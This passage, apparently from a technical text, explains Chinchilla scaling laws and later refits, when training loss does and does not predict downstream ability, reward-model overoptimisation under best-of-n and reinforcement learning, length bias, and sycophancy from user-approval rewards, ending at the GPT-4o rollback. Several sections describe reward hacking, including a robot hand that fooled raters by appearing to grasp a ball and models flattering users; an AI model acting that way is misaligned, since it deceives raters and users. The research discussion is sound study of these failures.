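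Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a compute budget ten times larger calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. They attributed the earlier result partly to using a training schedule of the same length for every run. Loss midway through a long schedule is higher than it would be at the end of a schedule planned to stop at that point, which made shorter training look worse than it was.

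They summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

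DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens using about the same computation. The published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.09.

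The formula also shows how to split a compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a 1% increase in N requires a 1% cut in D. The size term then falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. At the best split these changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Gopher the two products are 0.018 and 0.070, so the model was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

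The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured points in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% at typical sizes.

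| Fit | Model | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The corrected fit ranks the two models in the same order but halves the gap between them. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, and the study's two other methods also suggested about 20. The corrected constants remove this contradiction. With them, Chinchilla's two products are both about 0.028, so its split was close to ideal.

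The original confidence interval for the key exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required around 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data points again and found that the interval should be more than forty times wider. Both checks still supported scaling parameters and data equally. Although the measured losses were sound, researchers made mistakes in 2020 and 2022 in how they planned the runs and fitted curves to the results.

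### Did the tests agree with the loss?

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in loss by only a few hundredths of a nat, but Chinchilla's test scores were much higher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on four of them.

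Direct measurements also showed a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75, a difference in loss of 0.08 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on this comparison because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

This is good evidence for using the loss as a selection rule, but it comes from one pair of large models. The two had similar architectures and were trained on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions, so the comparison is weak evidence about models trained on different data.

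As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a small one on many more tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Comparing models trained on different text

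*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a falling loss usefully predicts test scores. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, reversed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

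That figure measures how often someone can extrapolate from small models to a large one, which is harder than ranking two finished models. A score that rises noisily or all at once is hard to forecast, yet the model with the lower loss may still be the better one. Some irregularity also comes from the range of models tested. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend among models with a narrow range of losses, while another found a clearer trend across a wider range. Tasks on which models with lower loss score worse are a more serious problem, because choosing a model by its loss then means choosing the wrong one.

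A comparison of models at the same loss can reverse when researchers measure the loss on a different validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho used CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, to compare models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code in 100 programming languages.

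Each model probably has an advantage on text like its training data. Training on C4 lowers loss on C4 more than it improves conversation, so at equal C4 loss, the C4 model is worse at conversation. RedPajama includes a lot of code, which gives its models a similar advantage on programming text. Neither validation set measures general ability.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied the same link with over 6,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models). They plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, and found that the points followed a curve of the form

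test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the kind of model can reach on each. They then changed one part of the training at a time. Different training data moved the curve substantially. Model size, context length (how much text the model sees at once) and the optimiser settings they tried hardly moved it. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a minor effect.

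Even the architecture mattered little. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones. Mamba instead carries a running summary forward. When both were trained on C4 at about 420 million parameters, Llama had an average text loss of 3.58 and an average test loss of 4.78, while Mamba had 3.61 and 4.75.

Validation loss did not correctly rank models trained on different corpora. The Mamba model trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, had an average loss of 3.41 over five validation sets, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, had 3.63. The Pile model nevertheless had the higher average test loss, at 4.70 compared with 3.88. Much of that gap comes from MMLU, but the FineWeb-Edu model still has the lower average without it. The Pile model's average validation loss was low largely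 because one of the five validation sets was drawn from the Pile.

Loss is therefore a good guide for ranking models trained on the same data but a poor one for choosing the data. Even the ranking is approximate. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu text, but their average test losses were 4.04 and 3.88. The tests also measured loss on correct answers, not the share of questions a model got right. On one science test, ARC-Challenge, Mamba's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never beat chance.

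### Small experiments with the data held fixed

If loss ranks models reliably on fixed data, researchers could compare designs on tiny models and save most of the compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small those models can be by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

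The scaling laws appeared only after extensive tuning of the settings that engineers choose for each training run, such as the learning rate. When 4 or 16 combinations of settings were tried for each model size, the best losses followed no visible law. A rough law appeared at 64 combinations and an accurate one at 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An earlier view that small models are too irregular for scaling laws may therefore reflect poor tuning.

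As a trial, the team revisited whether a transformer should rescale its internal signals before or after each block of computation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Small experiments favoured rescaling before the block, which is the modern practice. At equal loss, models of both designs had similar accuracy on several easy tests, so loss was a fair basis for comparing them.

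Long extrapolations were less reliable. Scaling laws fitted to separate sets of 128 runs agreed near the measured sizes but diverged far beyond them, mostly because their estimates of E, the irreducible loss, differed. When each design had its own E, the curves predicted that the older design would eventually reach a lower loss than the modern one, but when both shared the same E, the modern design stayed ahead. A comparison of predicted losses at a very large scale can therefore depend on an assumption about E that small runs cannot test.

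*Small-Scale Experiments* goes further and claims that loss "fully captures capability" when the data are fixed. The evidence does not support a claim that strong. It comes mainly from tests that can be run on a model straight after pretraining, and in two other lines of work, lower loss did not lead to better results after a further step.

### Lower loss, worse results after adaptation

In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in masked symbols in molecules written as strings. They then used the models to predict 36 properties, including quantum-chemical quantities and activity against HIV.

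In one experiment, researchers kept the data and model size fixed and saved 17 checkpoints over four passes through the data. The loss fell throughout. When they fine-tuned each checkpoint to predict a property, performance levelled off early. When they froze the model and trained only a linear predictor on its internal representation, lower loss went with poorer predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks. Average performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

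A mismatch between training and test molecules cannot explain this, because the loss on the test molecules fell too. The models became better at filling in the strings without becoming more useful for predicting the molecules' properties. Past some point, learning more about the grammar of the strings may not help with predicting how the molecules behave. Larger models usually transferred better, so loss was still a useful guide to model size, but it was a poor guide to when to stop training. The result may not carry over to models of ordinary language, because these models were specialised and small, with under 5 million parameters in the main one.

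In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was over 2% worse on several standard tests, and about level with a checkpoint trained on only half as much text.

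To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its loss. Early in training, the model improves faster than this damage grows. Later the damage grows faster, and the loss measured after adding noise starts to rise. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and at high learning rates it showed the same pattern. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can adapt.

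The OLMo-1B comparison is flawed because the checkpoints came from one run and stopped at different learning rates, but the effect still appeared in the small experiments, which removed this difference. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, though, while the effect in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. It is still unclear whether larger models avoid the effect or only show it later in training.

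For both the chemical models and OLMo-1B, the loss correctly measured how well the model predicted strings or text. But the developers wanted good performance after adaptation, and the loss stopped tracking that within the first of four passes through the data for the chemical models, and only after about 2.5 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B. A team can check for this by fine-tuning and testing a few checkpoints before deciding how long to train.

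### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some test scores jump suddenly even though loss curves are smooth. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, where small models scored near chance on a task and larger ones suddenly did well. If such jumps are real, a team watching the loss could get little warning of a new ability.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the test metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰, which rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Scores on a test that accepts only complete answers therefore stay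 near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even though the share of correct digits rises steadily.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Alongside accuracy, they used two continuous measures: the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities. All three started to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. They proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack.

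How often scores jump as models get larger depends on how researchers count jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises a statistic used by Schaeffer and colleagues that divides the total gain across model sizes by the median step between them. If four increasingly large models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

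In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small Pythia models of five sizes through training, with ten random starting points for each size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing of this rise varied with the starting point, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it.

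The jump in probability is not conclusive by itself, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is an improvement of 4.6 nats but looks flat on a chart of probabilities. Baherwani and colleagues therefore examined attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. They copied attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, and recovered most of the ability. In a simpler artificial task, even the loss fell in steps, one each time the model learned another piece of the rule.

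The metric can create or exaggerate a jump, but it does not explain every jump. The average loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills are learned abruptly, because it combines many skills learned at different times. Suppose that one skill affects one token in 10,000, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 when the model learns it. The average then drops by about 0.0005 nats, roughly a hundredth of the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla under the published formula. A team that cares about a particular ability has to test for it, preferably with a score that gives partial credit, so that any gradual progress is visible.

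### Truthfulness, helpfulness and intent

The loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that raise a popular myth endorse it, a model minimizes its expected loss by endorsing the myth 70% of the time in that context. Better prediction may still make a model more truthful in practice, because facts help it predict most text. Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 29.5% for Gopher.

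A model can predict text well without being helpful. For example, when a question on a web page is part of an exam paper, the most probable continuation is another question, which is useless to someone who wanted an answer.

A model's prediction loss can improve with little change in the toxicity of the text it generates. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted passages from each of two models, Chinchilla and Gopher, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. Chinchilla had the lower loss, but its average toxicity score was 0.087, negligibly different from Gopher's 0.081.

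The loss is even less useful for judging a model's intent. A good predictor must be able to continue both fraudulent and honest emails, since its training text contains both. Two models that give the same probabilities on the held-out text have the same loss, even if they would behave differently when running someone's computer. To tell them apart, developers have to look at what each model writes and does.

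## Learned helpfulness scores and how far they can be optimised

Developers ask people to compare a model's answers to find out whether they are helpful. People cannot read every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, so a reward model scores the answers instead.

### From comparisons to a score

A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer together. To link these numbers to people's choices, developers normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

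P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32 and 1.49, so the model gives a 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 69% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the person chooses A, and 1.17 if they choose B. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, with a larger change when the model had given that choice a lower probability.

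The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it. If 69% of people prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.8 higher than B, so the reward model learns how strong a preference is from how often people disagree. Like the log loss in pretraining, this loss favours accurate probabilities, but only for answers like those that people compared. A model optimised to raise its score soon writes different kinds of answers.

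Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest r, and reinforcement learning usually maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ is the penalty weight (β in an earlier section, but the curves below have a β of their own). The best possible model under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.2, the gap of 0.8 between A and B multiplies the odds in favour of A by e⁴, about 55. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the model now gives A 98% of the time, although three people in ten prefer B.

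### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring how true quality changes under this pressure requires many human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and whose score they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

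They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores throughout. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

One example uses a proxy with 12 million parameters to choose answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and the top answer among 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the gold score for "A sponge", which suggests that the gold model can also misjudge answers.

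### The two curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score,

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of moving away from the starting model, and β is how quickly that benefit runs out.

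For best-of-n, R is αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd. R peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples to reach.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
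| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Six samples give three quarters of the possible gain. The result with a thousand samples is only slightly worse than the optimum, so an experiment that stopped there would barely detect the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is strong evidence for the formula because they chose it before collecting the new data. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted a formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated, but they had already seen the later data when they chose that formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

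For reinforcement learning, the gain αd − βd log d has slope α − β log d − β, which is zero at the peak, d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain there is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. If β is 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats. A modest error in estimating β can thus move the planned stopping point a long way, but the curve is flat enough near its top to limit the loss. Training to 20 nats when β is really 0.5 still gives a gain of 1.12. The formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

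Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's scores being less reliable for answers unlike those in its training data.

### Larger reward models, more comparisons and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models were harder to overoptimise. In best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with its logarithm. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β fell as the proxy grew. A team could therefore estimate the peak for a large proxy from experiments with small ones.

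More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and training on them four times gave 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. A larger penalty made the model settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, so it acted like stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent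 version, and that limit may already have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

### The gap between labels and intent

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their experiment covers only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. In real training, the labels can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people giving feedback judged by appearance, so even a proxy that matched their judgement perfectly would have rewarded the trick.

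*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 language-model study in which training with a reward model built from human preferences raised performance as perceived by human evaluators by 9.4, while actual performance fell by 1.8. A gold curve based on human ratings would have shown steady improvement. The curves from the 2022 experiment are therefore an optimistic guide to real reward models, because the gold score in that experiment was correct by definition.

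### Newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with current open models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. Earlier work had found no clean rule for the effect of data, but they proposed that the peak gain grows with the square root of log M.

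The reasoning starts from two limits. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a model that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever it knows. And M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If a share p of those answers is relevant to the current prompt, nobody can do better than pick the best of about 2pM. Together these give

gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

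With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the second limit is 6.4 nats, so moving the model further than that cannot help. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 8.7 nats and the largest possible gain by 17%. The share p is a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, so the formula is better for planning how fast the distance can grow with the data than for finding an exact stopping point. The formula explains why gains stop but not why they turn into losses, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, and selecting harder on such an estimate never lowers the expected gold score.

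In the experiments, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gain. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart for that proxy, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The pattern held when the team added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with the exp(r/λ) reweighting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They did not train a language model against the proxies, so the results confirm the effect of data on the peak but do not test the reinforcement-learning curve again.

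### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does this by rearranging the exp(r/λ) rule above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. An answer's reward is λ times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

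Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven penalty weights each, and had GPT-4 judge how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, models often peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse before the first pass ended.

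The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than the exact shape of the fall. The fall also depended on the model and training method. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell almost immediately, while that of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO fell little or not at all.

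Since GPT-4 was the judge, these results still say little about people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They generated no new texts but shifted weight towards those that a proxy scored highly, and asked how the average human rating changed. For small shifts they derived a gain of about

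A d + B d²

with d again the square root of the KL divergence. This is the best-of-n curve, with A for α and −B for β. The constant A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B depends on how good the texts are at the proxy's extremes, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves.

Choi and colleagues estimated both constants from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Using both A and B gave better predictions than using A alone. They checked the method only up to 0.1 nats, and choosing the better of two answers already uses 0.19. At 0.1 nats and a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations. When they trained a model with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model, the gain was about half the idealised amount at the same distance. Human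 ratings therefore give the curve some support, but only near its start.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually compare reward models by *accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. This is sensible for best-of-n, because only the order of the scores determines which answer is selected. A reward model that always orders answers correctly is the best possible one for best-of-n.

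Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model writes two answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5 while another scores them 0.05 and −0.05. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a much weaker training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a language model's own answers. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. In this example, the second reward model's variance is 100 times lower, so the lower bound on training time is about 4.6 times higher.

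They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with an existing reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the language model's own answers and others between answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. The table shows four of the six proxies, rescaled to a common range.

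| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of prompts with own answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| No prompts with own answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold score, but with longer training the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across the proxies, the gain in gold score after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation should not be taken as typical, because Razin and colleagues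 had built one of the six proxies to be accurate but slow to raise the gold score. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with many more reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. They also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with its average result on these tests.

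The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the results was much weaker with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model against 17 reward models. The worst reward models gave poor results, but all those that suited the model and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark led to about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when a reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest scorers brought little improvement. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

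The table from Razin and colleagues suggests one reason. The proxy trained without the language model's own answers was 76% accurate on the dataset but only 59% accurate on that model's answers, so a benchmark made up of other models' answers would overrate it.

Other studies agree that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well training with it will work. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. For models trained with DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a model's implied reward ranked answers and the quality of its summaries. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts accuracy for how much harm each wrong ranking does in training, since some errors are harmless or even useful. The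 adjusted measure usually predicts results better, but the correlation can still be weak. A team can use accuracy to reject bad reward models, but to choose among good ones it has to train with them and compare the results.

### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known feature that raises a learned score without necessarily improving the answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those people choose. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model's only input is length. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when longer answers score 0.41 points higher, whether the extra length is information or padding. This gap accurately reflects the 60% preference, but with λ = 0.1, the best model under the training objective would favour the longer of two otherwise equally likely answers by almost 58 to 1.

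Reward models can pick up other surface features in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as characters. Replacing the reward model with a written checklist may not help much. In one checklist system cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

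Developers have tried to remove the preference for longer answers, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models trained to avoid length bias and still found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in three tests. With the paper's own correction, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.44. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because a detailed answer can deserve a higher score.

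For the same reason, removing the correlation can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods, balancing the lengths in the data and separating length from quality inside the reward model, both reduced the correlation but made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the reward model failed more than twice as often. Training pressure may also shift to another surface feature once longer answers no longer score higher.

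Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, but quality still rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. At small distances, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. They also found that length explained more of the implied reward in small models and in models held close to the starting point. A KL limit therefore does not protect against the use of length as a shortcut, which is among the first things a model learns.

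A better check is to test the reward model on cases where length and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected such cases from 140,000 public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, selecting comparisons where people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A reward model that scores answers mostly by length will do badly on this set even if its overall accuracy is high.

### When the score is a sound guide

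A learned score is most reliable over short distances, on answers like those that people compared. Best-of-n with a handful of samples is a use of this kind. Developers who want to go further can collect new comparisons as the model changes, and Gao and colleagues worked out what this should gain under their curve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

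d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one round gives 1.36 and four rounds give 3.24. This is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The predicted gain also grows without limit as rounds are added, because the calculation relies on the part of the curve near zero, where the formula fails. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time.

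*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the reason for retraining with a toy experiment. The "answers" are points on a plane, and a tiny reward model learns to score the points that the starting policy tends to choose. As training moves the policy elsewhere, the reward model becomes less accurate, and the true reward rises and then falls. Retraining the reward model with more weight on the policy's current region restores its accuracy there. Three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled.

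Developers also need to know when to stop optimising. They cannot judge this from the reward model's score, which is still rising when quality starts to fall, so they need people to rate the current model's answers at intervals. Trial runs with smaller models may reduce this work. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model, the larger one gained less but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is only weak evidence because they compared just two sizes, and the KL divergence at which quality peaks under best-of-n does not carry over to reinforcement learning.

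Even careful ratings show only the point where further optimisation stops making people like the answers more. If the model has learned to look right to its raters, as the robot hand did, the actual quality of its answers may have peaked earlier.

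## User approval as a reward, and sycophancy

Developers pay raters to compare answers, but users give feedback for free. Anyone chatting with ChatGPT can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and since the product exists to serve these people, their approval seems a natural proxy for helpfulness. But people often like being agreed with, so a reward based on approval can reinforce *sycophancy*, which means endorsing or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement.

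### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 added a reward based on users' clicks, but it also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its written rules of behaviour discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

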